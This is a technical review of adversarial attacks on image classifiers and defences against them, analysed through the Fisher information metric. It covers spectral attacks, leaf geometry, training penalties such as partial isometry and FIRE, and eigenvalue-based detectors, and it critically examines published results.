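Using the second measurement removes most of the errors but makes the classifier 40 times easier to fool. The top eigenvector now points almost exactly along that measurement. The second measurement is the better guide to the class, so the vulnerability is not a training failure. The classifier is fragile because the classes differ along this measurement by far less than the Euclidean limit on the attack. Ilyas and colleagues analysed normally distributed classes in a similar way and traced the vulnerability to this mismatch between the geometry of the data and the attacker's measure of size. √λ1 rises only about fourfold, so λ1 understates the damage.

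Shared features would also explain why perturbations transfer, because different networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. They may also account for the asymmetry in Zhao and colleagues' table. Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on fragile features, so a perturbation that fools it has to alter robust features, which ordinary networks also use. A perturbation made for an ordinary network can work by altering fragile features that the adversarially trained network makes little use of.

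Later work has narrowed the claim. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed fooling inputs that barely transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them learns nothing useful about the classes, so some sensitive directions are accidents of one network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features are far less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by matching altered copies of the same image or filling in missing patches. Robust features kept much more of their usefulness. The training task, as well as the images, may therefore affect which fragile directions a network acquires.

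## Curvature, and directions the classifier ignores

The input Fisher matrix G(x) describes a classifier at a single input x. A fooling perturbation moves the input some distance from x, and the directions the classifier is sensitive to and those it ignores can both change along the way.

### Surfaces of constant output

All K probabilities stay constant along a path that follows the ignored directions at each point, so the inputs that such paths can reach from x form a surface of constant output. If G has rank r everywhere near x, this surface has d − r dimensions there. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and the full rank of 9, that is 775 dimensions. Two such surfaces never meet, because each input has only one output, and together they fill the space around x. Geometers call this arrangement a foliation and each surface a leaf.

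With two inputs and two classes, the leaves are curves, like contour lines on a map. Tron and colleagues use the example of XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Let a and b be the two inputs measured from the centre of the unit square. Tron and colleagues' trained network has the same shape as a simple model whose logit difference in favour of "1" is −cab, with c a positive constant. This model answers "1" when a and b have opposite signs, and its leaves are the hyperbolas on which ab is constant. At the centre the gradient is zero, so the model ignores both directions and the rank falls from 1 to 0. Such an input is called singular. The two lines on which the classes tie cross there, so they don't form a single smooth curve.

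The leaves do not always show where the training data were. Shi-Garrier drew them for a small recurrent network that receives three successive values of a changing quantity and predicts a normal distribution for the next one. That distribution has two parameters, so the network ignores one of the three input directions and the leaves are again curves. The network's relative error was 16% in a gap in the training data and 0.2% elsewhere, but the leaves looked the same in both regions.

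### Do the responsive directions form surfaces too?

Two responsive directions, chosen at every input, define a path that goes a short way along the first, then along the second, then back along the first and back along the second. The path usually misses its starting point by a small gap. By Frobenius' theorem, the responsive directions join into surfaces if these gaps always lie in responsive directions, provided the directions vary smoothly and their number stays constant.

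In *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, Tron and Fioresi (2024) ran this test on digit classifiers at 100 random inputs. GeLU, in the table, is a smooth function similar to ReLU.

| Activation function | Responsive directions | Dimensions after adding the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 9 |
| GeLU | 9 | 44.84 |
| Sigmoid | 9 | 45 |

Nine directions form 36 pairs, so if every pair produced a gap in a new direction, there would be 45 directions in total. With smooth activations, almost every pair did, so the responsive directions of those networks do not form surfaces.

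ReLU networks meet this condition because they are linear within each region of the input space. The gradients of the logit differences, which span the responsive directions, are constant within a region, so both kinds of leaf are flat there. This argument doesn't apply at the boundaries between regions. Tron and Fioresi prove that the boundaries have zero volume and contain every input at which the rank changes, so almost every input has a well-behaved piece of leaf around it, but a path of any substantial length crosses boundaries.

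Surfaces of constant output continue across the boundary with a kink because the output is continuous, but responsive surfaces may not continue across it. For example, a classifier might have input (x₁, x₂, x₃) and logits x₁, x₂ + max(0, x₁ + x₃) and 0. Its responsive surfaces are the planes of constant x₃ where x₁ + x₃ is negative, and the planes of constant x₂ − x₃ where it is positive. The plane x₃ = 0 meets the boundary x₁ + x₃ = 0 along the line (0, t, 0), and each point of that line belongs to a different plane on the other side. A path that moves only in responsive directions can therefore reach any input on the far side and return on a different plane. Such a path can connect any two inputs, although only two of the three directions are responsive at each point.

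### Following the turn

The most sensitive direction turns for two reasons. First, the Jacobian J changes when the input crosses into another linear region, or everywhere if the network has smooth activations. Second, the class probabilities change even within a linear region, where J is fixed, and this can turn the top eigenvector if there are at least three classes.

In the XOR formula, the top eigenvector at (a, b) points along (b, a). From (0.20, 0.25), the nearest tie is 0.200 away, but a straight step along the eigenvector reaches a tie at a length of 0.256. A step longer than 0.40 also crosses the second boundary, and the original answer returns.

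The two-step spectral attack of Tron and colleagues moves 60% of the permitted length along the top eigenvector at x. It then recomputes G and moves the remaining length along the new top eigenvector, with the sign that avoids turning back. From (0.20, 0.25) with a limit of 0.25, the first step leads to about (0.083, 0.156). The eigenvector there is 28 degrees from the horizontal instead of 39, and the second step crosses the boundary. The attack needs a total length of 0.244, which removes about a fifth of the straight step's excess length.

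The published derivation describes the turn with the Riemann curvature tensor, which measures how a space departs from flatness. In coordinates that make geodesics through x straight, a second step w taken after a first step v has a squared output length of approximately

‖w‖² + ⅓ wᵀR_v w

where R_v combines the curvature tensor with v. This curvature cannot distinguish one network from another, however. Where responsive surfaces exist and G has full rank, the network maps them onto the output distributions without changing carried-back length. They therefore have the curvature of a sphere of radius 2, which is ¼ everywhere. With two classes they are curves, for which this kind of curvature is always zero. The correction is also small. After a first step that moves the output by 0.5, it changes the squared length of the second by at most 2%.

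The leaves' extrinsic curvature, which is how they bend in ordinary Euclidean space, does differ between networks. Tron and colleagues plot it for XOR and find it strongest near the centre and along the diagonals. Their algorithm evaluates G a second time instead of computing either kind of curvature.

### What the second step gains

For XOR, Tron and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden units and attacked 5,000 random points, with perturbation limits of up to 0.5. The two-step attack did better at most limits. They report a largest advantage of almost one percentage point in a small square around the centre, and half a percentage point over the whole unit square. In the small square, both attacks began to fail at limits just above 0.1, as one would expect if long steps cross both boundaries.

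The final version of the paper, *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations*, adds a comparison with AutoAttack. These are the shares of the handwritten test digits that each attack fooled, by Euclidean limit:

| Limit | ReLU: one step | ReLU: two steps | ReLU: AutoAttack | Sigmoid: one step | Sigmoid: two steps | Sigmoid: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
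| 0.5 | 8.8% | 9.3% | 9.0% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| 1.0 | 30.9% | 34.9% | 38.6% | 32.6% | 33.9% | 32.4% |
| 1.5 | 61.4% | 66.6% | 71.6% | 59.9% | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| 2.0 | 82.0% | 86.2% | 90.9% | 80.5% | 84.5% | 90.6% |
| 3.0 | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| 4.0 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 100% |

The second step raises the fooling rate by up to five percentage points, far more than chance would produce on a full test set. Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. At a limit of 0.4, the rates are 67.3% for one step, 71.8% for two and 73.7% for AutoAttack. The gain is largest at intermediate limits, because the direction has little room to turn over a short perturbation, and a long one usually fools the network even without the second step.

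The claim in the paper's abstract that the new attack is more efficient at every limit holds against the one-step attack but not against AutoAttack, which does better through most of the middle range. At the smallest limit, AutoAttack does worse than a single spectral step on the sigmoid network, so it must have missed some fooling inputs unless the attacks were scored differently.

The two-step attack's gain could come from curvature or only from recomputing the gradient after the first step. For XOR there is no difference, because with two classes the top eigenvector lies along the gradient, and apart from the choice of sign the attack is an ordinary two-step gradient attack. With ten classes the two attacks could differ, but the published comparisons do not include a two-step gradient attack with the same 60:40 split. Each spectral step, as implemented, needs one gradient per class, so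 two steps on digits take about as much computation as 20 steps of PGD.

The results are good evidence that the sensitive direction turns enough to matter. PGD already exploits this by recomputing its gradient at every step, and nothing in the tables suggests that the Fisher metric tracks this change any better.

### Do all the training data lie on one leaf?

In *Model-centric Data Manifold*, Grementieri and Fioresi proposed that all valid images lie on a single one of the responsive surfaces, the data leaf, which for digits would have only nine dimensions. The other surfaces would hold noisier images.

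Their evidence comes from paths between images. At each step, they took the straight line from the current image to the destination, kept only its responsive part and moved 0.1 in that direction. In the examples they show, paths of at most 5,000 steps connected test digits of different classes. Other paths reached mirrored digits that resemble letters, which the network had not been trained to recognise. When they started from a digit with noise added in the ignored directions, the path ended after 10,000 steps at a noisy version of its destination instead of a clean digit.

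Longer walks in the ignored directions turned a digit into what looked like pure noise, but the network still assigned a high probability to the original class. Grementieri and Fioresi concluded that the amount of noise distinguishes one leaf from another. But they had followed a random direction, projecting it onto the ignored ones at each step. With 775 of 784 directions ignored, the projection keeps about 99% of a random vector's squared length, so the walk adds noise almost by construction. A walk directed towards another digit would be a fairer test.

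The paths are weaker evidence than they look. Five thousand steps of 0.1 add up to a length of 500, whereas two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart (or 91, if the pixels are standardised in the usual way). The method cannot return to the leaf after a small error, so errors can accumulate over such a distance. The paths also cross many linear regions, and the three-input example shows that responsive paths can then connect images that share no low-dimensional surface. However, the failed path from the noisy digit suggests that some barrier exists, at least for this search method.

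A more basic difficulty is that no two inputs within a small piece of a responsive surface have the same output, because every direction along the surface changes the output. If slanting a "7" slightly leaves its class probabilities unchanged, the slanted digit is not on the same small piece as the original. For both digits to lie on one surface, the surface would have to leave the area around the original and come back, and it would have to do so for every harmless variation in handwriting.

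Grementieri and Fioresi used a partly trained network because the eigenvalues of G shrink late in training, and they feared that the rank of G was no longer constant. Tron and Fioresi found the same shrinkage in a fully trained network. After training, but not before, the eigenvalues were much smaller at digits than at random noise. Tron and Fioresi took this as a sign that digits lie close to singular points. Saturation is a simpler explanation. It shrinks every eigenvalue, but whether the classifier ignores a direction depends only on J. Scaling down the logits by a constant would enlarge the eigenvalues again without moving the leaves.

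Fioresi is more cautious in later work. The link between the leaves and a low-dimensional data surface remains a conjecture in the 2024 paper with Tron. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* defines a data leaf as any leaf that contains at least one data point, so there could be as many data leaves as images.

### Fooling inputs and the data leaf

If clean images did share a leaf, it might be possible to detect fooling inputs by checking whether they lie off it. The gradient-sign step generally leaves the leaf, because taking the signs of the gradient's entries usually adds a component in directions the classifier ignores.

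Shi-Garrier investigated this with a digit classifier taken from the tenth epoch of training, following Grementieri and Fioresi. He attacked test digits with the gradient-sign step, projected the results back onto the data leaf and compared the predictions. In one plotted run of the path algorithm, the path stopped moving away from its start after about 100 iterations, and the class probabilities stayed constant from then on. In the thesis, Shi-Garrier also constructed the reverse of a fooling input, a digit that people recognise at once but that the network classifies with low confidence.

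Geometry limits what such a projection can repair. The difference between the image and the closest point on the leaf is perpendicular to the responsive directions at that point, so it lies in an ignored direction. Removing it changes the output only at second order or when the move crosses into another linear region. An attacker can also keep the image on its original leaf within each linear region by following the loss gradient in very small steps, so an image can be on the leaf and still fool the network.

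The thesis also examines distances between images, using 20 from the training set and 20 from the test set. It follows leaf paths of 5,000 iterations under a standard network and an adversarially trained one. Carried-back length is a problematic way to compare the two networks because it depends on how confident each one is, so rescaling the logits would change it without changing the leaves. Euclidean length avoids this problem, but it is meaningful only if the path reaches its destination.

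### Visible changes that leave the output alone

A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer when a picture is changed to show something else. This is called excessive invariance.

Some invariance is necessary. A digit classifier should ignore the thickness of the pen stroke, and with ten classes it can respond to at most nine directions at any input. The invariance is excessive when a surface of constant output contains pictures that people would put in different classes.

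*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) shows how extreme this can be. It uses invertible networks, which discard nothing, so an image can be rebuilt exactly from the network's final numbers. Some of these numbers are the logits, and the rest are "nuisance" variables that play no part in the classification. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another and ran the network backwards, which produced a picture with exactly the first image's logits. With ordinary training, they could get virtually any image classified as any class this way, so the nuisance variables evidently carried most of what people see.

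The paper attributes the fault to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for using enough information to label the training images. Once a few cues are enough, the loss doesn't reward the network for using the others. The proposed remedy, independence cross-entropy, also trains the network to keep information about the class out of the nuisance variables. After this training, a separate classifier could predict little about the class from those variables, and changing them no longer changed what the image showed. The paper also reports better results on altered digits whose training versions contain a misleading cue. Ordinary networks relied on that cue instead of the digit's shape and failed when the cue was no longer reliable.

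Small eigenvalues don't prevent this failure, and reducing them can make it worse. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same probabilities has a λ1 of zero everywhere and no fooling perturbations. In less extreme cases, a lower λ1 lengthens the step needed for a given output change, whether or not the step changes what the picture shows. For example, if λ1 falls from 0.36 to 0.01, the step needed to move the output by 0.1 grows from about 0.17 to 1.

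We can quantify the conflict using the earlier guarantee that no perturbation shorter than δ/L changes the answer, because it also applies to perturbations that should change the answer. In the earlier example of two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point on the inner sphere is only 0.3 from the other class. If the classifier is certain at that point, its margin is π/2, and its output must move at least that far while the input moves 0.3. This requires an average speed of at least 5.2, so λ1 must reach at least 27 somewhere along the way. A network trained to keep λ1 below 27 everywhere can't be certain on the inner sphere and also correct on the outer one.

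For photographs, the usual limits on perturbation size are small enough that the true class rarely changes within them. With larger limits, it can be impossible for a classifier to be both robust and accurate. For example, if pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.5 allows every image to be changed into the same uniform grey square, so a classifier that resists all such perturbations must give every image the same answer.

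Standard attacks cannot detect excessive invariance, because they search for changes in the answer and treat an unchanged answer as a success for the classifier. Detecting it requires a person, or some other independent judge, to decide when the picture's true class has changed.

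## Training and detection methods built on the metric

A large λ1 means that some small input change moves the output a long way, so an obvious defence is to penalise λ1 during training. This requires a lot of computation, because finding λ1 takes one gradient per class for every training image, and lowering it takes derivatives of those gradients. Defences built on the Fisher metric differ mainly in how they avoid this computation.

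### Shrinking the eigenvalues

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, began with the loss

L + μλ1

where L is the ordinary training loss and μ sets the strength of the penalty. They then made two replacements. Instead of G(x), they used the Fisher matrix of the output itself, with the K probabilities as its variables. This is a K×K diagonal matrix with entries 1/pᵢ. Instead of its largest eigenvalue, they used its trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues and so cannot be smaller than the largest. The final loss is

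L + μ Σᵢ 1/pᵢ

Using the trace does little harm, but it was unnecessary because the largest eigenvalue of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry. Replacing G(x) with the diagonal matrix D is a serious mistake. G(x) equals RᵀDR, where R holds the rates at which the probabilities change with the input. The final loss leaves out R, the only factor that describes how the network responds to its input. Two networks that give the training images the same probabilities therefore get the same penalty, even if one is far more sensitive than the other.

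With two classes, the penalty can even work against its purpose. In that case λ1 = p₁p₂‖∇s‖², where s is the difference between the logits, and the penalty 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ equals 1/(p₁p₂). For a given slope ∇s, lowering the penalty raises λ1. Logistic regression, starting from a probability of 0.99, shows what happens when training lowers the penalty by shrinking the logits:

| Logits multiplied by | Penalty | λ1, in units of ‖w‖² | Distance to a tie, in units of 1/‖w‖ |
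|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.0099 | 4.60 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.0207 | 4.60 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.0024 | 4.60 |

Halving the logits cuts the penalty by 88% but doubles λ1. Dividing them by ten lowers both the penalty and λ1. Neither change moves the boundary between the classes, so the same perturbations fool the original classifier and both rescaled versions.

Shen and colleagues argue that very confident answers are fragile, because 1/pᵢ becomes very large when some probability approaches zero. But these values are the eigenvalues of D, not of G(x), and saturation makes the eigenvalues of G(x) small.

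The penalty closely resembles label smoothing, a common training technique that, for K classes, replaces the correct class's target of 1 with 1 − α + α/K and gives every other class a target of α/K. Both methods discourage extreme probabilities. With ten classes and μ = 0.022, a value Shen and colleagues used for handwritten digits, their loss on a single image is lowest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.30 and the others have 0.078 each. Label smoothing with α = 0.78 has the same optimum. Away from the optimum the two methods differ, because 1/p grows much faster than −log p as p approaches zero, although Shi-Garrier calls them equivalent. Shen and colleagues consider their method easier to explain because they derived it mathematically, but it loses that advantage when the derivation drops R.

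Shen and colleagues' own tests looked encouraging. On digits, with μ = 0.022, spectral steps of length 6 fooled the network less than 10% of the time, and it still classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. But ordinary gradient steps of the same length fooled it more than 60% of the time at a nearly identical μ. The spectral attack is supposed to be optimal, so it probably failed if a simple attack did so much better. They also ran nine attacks that search for short perturbations, and the average size needed rose by between 24% and 73%, but later tests with AutoAttack gave a very different result.

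### Making every responsive direction equally sensitive

Shi-Garrier and colleagues kept the Jacobian. They wanted every perturbation of length up to ε to move the output by no more than the margin δ, at least to first order. This means that

ηᵀGη ≤ (δ²/ε²) ηᵀη for every η

which is the same as λ1 ≤ δ²/ε². They then demanded more, that the two sides be equal in every responsive direction. In the thesis, Shi-Garrier justifies the stronger condition by reporting that it made networks more robust in experiments.

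To turn this into a penalty, describe the output by its first K−1 probabilities. For this derivation only, let J be their Jacobian, with K−1 rows and d columns, instead of the Jacobian of the logits. Their Fisher matrix is invertible, so it can be written as PᵀP for some square matrix P. Carrying it back to the inputs gives

G = JᵀPᵀPJ = AᵀA, where A = PJ

The matrices AᵀA and AAᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, but AAᵀ has only K−1 rows and columns. If J has full rank, all K−1 eigenvalues of AAᵀ are positive. They all equal δ²/ε² exactly when AAᵀ is that multiple of the identity matrix I, because a symmetric matrix with only one eigenvalue is a multiple of I. The condition is therefore

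PJJᵀPᵀ = (δ²/ε²) I

One suitable P comes from projecting the sphere of distributions onto a flat space. Its entry in row i and column j is

−√pᵢ / (√p_K (1 − √p_K)), plus 1/√pᵢ if i = j

Any other P with the same PᵀP gives an equivalent condition, because it differs from this one only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves a multiple of I unchanged.

The training loss adds the amount by which the network misses the condition:

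L + (β/(K−1)²) ‖PJJᵀPᵀ − (δ²/ε²) I‖

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

This penalty can raise eigenvalues as well as lower them. In the three-class example with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the positive eigenvalues are 0.334 and 0.126, and δ is 0.56. If ε is 1, the target for both is 0.31. The penalty would lower the first slightly and more than double the second. This would make the classifier more sensitive in a direction that mostly moves probability between the two less likely classes.

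The training code replaces δ with its upper bound, the distance to the uniform distribution, which worsens the problem. In this example the bound is 0.79, so the target becomes 0.62. The penalty would now raise both eigenvalues, even though a tie is only 0.89 away, already less than the intended ε of 1. For a completely certain prediction among ten classes, the bound makes the target 2.5 times too large.

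### What AutoAttack found

Shi-Garrier and colleagues compared their method with several others on handwritten digits, using AutoAttack and averaging over ten runs. The others included defensive distillation, which trains a network to copy another network's softened probabilities, and Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the squared entries of the Jacobian without using the Fisher metric. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly.

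| Training | Unaltered | L2 limit 1.5 | L∞ limit 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Partial isometry | 96.5% | 43.4% | 22.2% |
| Defensive distillation | 98.8% | 35.4% | 9.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 99.0% | 38.7% | 13.3% |
| Eigenvalue shrinking | 98.8% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 99.0% | 73.3% | 95.4% |

Partial isometry did best among the methods that do not train on perturbed images. It gained 7.7 percentage points over ordinary training at the L2 limit, but lost 2.5 points on unaltered digits. Adversarial training gained almost five times as much without losing accuracy on unaltered digits, although its training images were perturbed within an L∞ limit and the other two columns include an L2 test.

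Eigenvalue shrinking did far worse than no defence. Shrinking the logits alone would leave the true robustness unchanged, so either the penalty also moved the decision boundaries closer to the digits, or AutoAttack missed many fooling inputs for the ordinary network. Shi-Garrier and colleagues ran this rival method themselves, so the result may also depend on the penalty strength they chose.

An earlier experiment in the thesis, which used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 under an L∞ limit, was more favourable to partial isometry. Accuracy fell to 50% at a limit of 0.2 for the ordinary network, 0.325 for the adversarially trained one and 0.4 for the partially isometric one. This result seems to be the basis for the claim by Shi-Garrier and colleagues that their method beats adversarial training for large perturbations.

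The AutoAttack results contradict this. At a limit of only 0.15, AutoAttack reduced the partial isometry's accuracy to 22.2%, so PGD must have missed many fooling inputs. PGD was also badly suited to large limits, because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by 0.4 only if every step goes in the same direction. The adversarially trained network had been trained against perturbations of at most 0.2.

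The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker still. There the perturbations came from PGD attacks on a separate, ordinarily trained copy of the same type of network, DenseNet121:

| Training | Unaltered | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Partial isometry | 76.9% | 40.2% | 39.7% |
| Eigenvalue shrinking | 90.0% | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial, with gradient-sign steps | 80.8% | 68.8% | 66.6% |

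These perturbations exploit the weaknesses of an ordinary network, so they may do little to a network with different weaknesses, even one that a direct attack would easily fool. Doubling the limit hardly reduced the partial isometry's accuracy, which suggests that the larger perturbations were no better suited to fooling that network. The method also lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that it maintains the desired accuracy.

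Speed is a more convincing advantage over adversarial training. On digits, training with the penalty took less time than adversarial training with ten PGD steps, though almost six times as long as ordinary training. Shi-Garrier also points out that adversarial training protects mainly against the attack and perturbation limit used in training, and reports that an adversarially trained network lost accuracy faster than an ordinary one under Gaussian noise.

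### Penalising the output distance under attack

Other methods perturb the input and penalise the resulting change in the output. This penalty depends on how the network responds to its input but does not require computing an eigenvalue.

Virtual adversarial training, the method from 2015 that uses the top eigenvector, has the loss

L + β KL(p(x)‖p(x+η))

where η has a fixed length ε and lies along an estimate of that eigenvector. To leading order, the second term is ½βλ1ε². This is the penalty that Shen and colleagues set out to use, with R still in place. The method also applies to images without labels, because the penalty compares two outputs and never refers to the correct answer.

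TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, replaces the eigenvector with a search. Its loss is

L + β max KL(p(x)‖p(x+η)), over all allowed η

and PGD searches for the worst η. The first term rewards accuracy on the unaltered image, and the second keeps the output stable nearby. Picot and colleagues changed only the measure of distance. Their method, FIRE, uses the squared Fisher–Rao distance d²:

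L + β max d²(p(x), p(x+η)), over all allowed η

The two penalties are nearly proportional for small changes in the output but differ when the perturbation changes it drastically. Unlike the KL divergence, d² has an upper limit, so one badly misclassified image has less influence on FIRE's training.

Picot and colleagues trained each network five times and attacked the trained networks with AutoAttack. They limited the L∞ norm of each perturbation to 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for the other datasets.

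| Data | TRADES: unaltered | TRADES: attacked | FIRE: unaltered | FIRE: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3% | 94.3% | 99.2% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 50.5% | 86.0% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.6% | 25.9% | 61.0% | 26.4% |

The improvement of about one point on CIFAR-10 is larger than the variation between runs, roughly 0.3 points, but it may not come from the Fisher–Rao distance. The multiplier β was 12 for FIRE and 6 for TRADES. Because d² is about twice the KL divergence, FIRE's penalty on small changes was about four times as strong. In another comparison in the same paper, TRADES scored 52.1% under attack, more than FIRE, and 84.8% on unaltered images. The two methods may therefore differ mainly in how they balance accuracy and robustness. In the first comparison, FIRE trained faster on CIFAR-10, taking 11 hours compared with almost 14 for TRADES.

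A small theoretical example isolates the choice of distance better. Picot and colleagues took a logistic regression with two inputs and two equally common, normally distributed classes, centred at m and −m with the same covariance matrix Σ. Against an attack of Euclidean length ε, the error rate of a classifier with weights w is

Φ((ε‖w‖ − w·m) / √(wᵀΣw))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Multiplying w by a positive constant leaves this unchanged, so only the direction of w matters. In their example, with ε = 0.1, the most accurate direction classified 78.4% of ordinary points and 18.3% of attacked points correctly. The most robust direction achieved 60.8% and 30.9%.

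As β varied, FIRE produced solutions along the whole range of best compromises between these two. TRADES missed part of that range, including the solution with the highest average accuracy. This shows that the choice of distance can matter, but a deep network is far more flexible than a model with two weights, and the results on images show at most a modest benefit.

### Training on eigenvector steps

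Another method uses the top eigenvector to make training examples. In structured confidence perturbation, Wei and colleagues move each coordinate of an image by 8/255, in the direction given by the sign of the eigenvector's matching entry. They then train on the original and perturbed images with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They also tried a simpler method that needs no eigenvectors, single-point perturbation, which takes several gradient-sign steps to increase the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence from the original output.

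They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5, and also measured the median λ1:

| Training perturbations | Unaltered | Attacked | Median λ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector step | 82.7% | 70.5% | 0.029 |
| Single-point perturbation | 81.9% | 70.2% | 0.113 |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 64.9% | 0.301 |
| Gradient-sign steps with momentum | 81.9% | 64.1% | 0.226 |
| PGD | 78.9% | 62.4% | 0.144 |

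Under attack, both new methods scored at least five points higher than the others. Most of that gain can't be due to the Fisher eigenvector, since single-point perturbation did almost as well without it. The eigenvector step was ahead by 1.5 points on ResNet-50, but single-point perturbation did slightly better on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

The last column is further evidence that λ1 is a poor guide to robustness. TRADES produced a median λ1 twice that of PGD but did better under attack. The eigenvector step reduced the median to a quarter of the value for single-point perturbation but raised accuracy under attack by only 0.3 points.

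The published algorithm does not check which sign of the eigenvector raises the loss, so some of its training perturbations may make the correct answer more likely. To explain the results on Tiny-ImageNet, Wei and colleagues suggest that a single step is less reliable than several, and also that having many classes makes the estimate of G less precise. The first explanation fits the algorithm better, because the algorithm computes G from the gradients of all the classes, without sampling.

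The training perturbations were also more than three times as long, in Euclidean norm, as the longest allowed in testing, so the results don't show how well the networks resist perturbations as large as those they trained on.

### Rotating the sensitive directions

In *An Information Geometric Perspective to Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Naddeo, Bouaynaya and Shterenberg tried to hide the metric's eigenvectors rather than change its eigenvalues. They multiplied every image by a secret orthogonal matrix O, which rotates or reflects the input space, and trained a network on the results. The transformed images look like noise to a person, but O preserves the lengths of the image vectors and the angles between them.

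If H is the Fisher matrix of the trained network at the scrambled image Ox, the Fisher matrix with respect to the original pixels is OᵀHO. OᵀHO has the same eigenvalues as H, but its eigenvectors are rotated. The argument is that an attacker who trains a substitute network on ordinary images would therefore find the wrong directions.

However, scrambling protects a network only if it leads the network to learn a different function of the original image, and it doesn't do this for a fully connected network with normally distributed starting weights. If W is the first layer's weight matrix, O is the rotation and x is the original image, that layer computes WOx. The product WO starts with the same distribution as W, and gradient descent changes it exactly as it would change the weights of a network trained on ordinary images. The rotation therefore has no effect on average.

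Convolutional networks, by contrast, rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which scrambling destroys. The defence may therefore work on them, but for the same reason it lowers accuracy on unaltered images, from 98.2% to 94.5% for digits and from 93.3% to 76.8% for CIFAR-10. Naddeo and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 loss to using a network and settings chosen for ordinary images, and expect a larger network to recover it.

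The gradient-sign step and the spectral step, with perturbations 30% as long as the image, fooled the scrambled networks on 15% to 28% of the images, compared with 34% to 52% for eigenvalue shrinking. Both attacks take only one step, and the benefit depends on keeping O secret. Anyone who learns O can compute gradients through it as if it were another layer. An attacker who sees only the output probabilities can still search for fooling inputs by trial and error, as AutoAttack's gradient-free component does.

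### How far the best defences have got

None of these methods matches the 75.3% that the most robust model in Bunzel's compilation achieves on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wei and colleagues report 72.5% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but with an L2 limit of 0.5, so the figure is not comparable with Bunzel's.

Picot and colleagues' results suggest that extra data and a different training schedule improve robustness more than the Fisher–Rao distance does. Replacing the KL divergence with the Fisher–Rao distance raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack by one point, to 51.5%. When they added 500,000 extra images and changed the training schedule, their method, FIRE, reached 60.0% with a somewhat smaller network. Another method that used the same extra images reached 59.7%, so nearly all of this improvement was available without the Fisher–Rao distance.

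### Detecting fooling inputs from their eigenvalues

A detector tries to recognise fooling inputs without changing the classifier. Zhao and colleagues computed the 20 largest eigenvalues of G(x) for each image. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on these eigenvalues to separate fooling inputs from ordinary images and images with random noise.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fooling input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless image. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The columns marked "earlier" combine two older features: how close an image's internal activations are to those of training images, and how much the prediction varies when parts of the network are switched off at random.

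| Attack | Digits: eigenvalues | Digits: earlier | CIFAR-10: eigenvalues | CIFAR-10: earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 96.1% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 76.4% |
| Step towards a random wrong class | 98.5% | 95.8% | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Optimiser | 95.7% | 95.4% | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Spectral step | 93.1% | 86.0% | 98.0% | 93.5% |

The eigenvalues did better in nine of the ten comparisons. They also helped detect unfamiliar attacks. On digits, a detector trained only on steps towards a random wrong class scored at least 97.8% on every attack. One trained only on spectral steps did worst, scoring 89% to 92%.

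Both datasets have ten classes, so G(x) has at most nine positive eigenvalues. At least eleven of the 20 features are therefore zero apart from rounding errors. These features add no useful information, and the random forest could learn from rounding errors that another computer would not reproduce.

The positive eigenvalues may help detection mainly because they are larger when the classifier is uncertain. A perturbation that only just changes the answer leaves the image close to a tie between classes, where the output is most sensitive. In logistic regression, λ1 is about 25 times as large at a tie as at a probability of 0.99. The CIFAR-10 results partly fit this explanation, since detection was easiest for the optimiser, which tries to keep the change small, and hardest for the single gradient step. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their detector with one that uses only the highest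 class probability, which would have tested the explanation directly.

Martin and Elster used F, the Fisher matrix of the weights at a single input, reasoning that a large F suggests the input does not suit what the network has learned. One of their scores uses the direction v in which a training step would move the weights if the predicted label were correct. Half of vᵀFv approximates the KL divergence between the outputs before and after moving the weights by v. Another score uses v rescaled to length 1, and a third is the trace of F. The time to compute each score grows only linearly with the number of weights.

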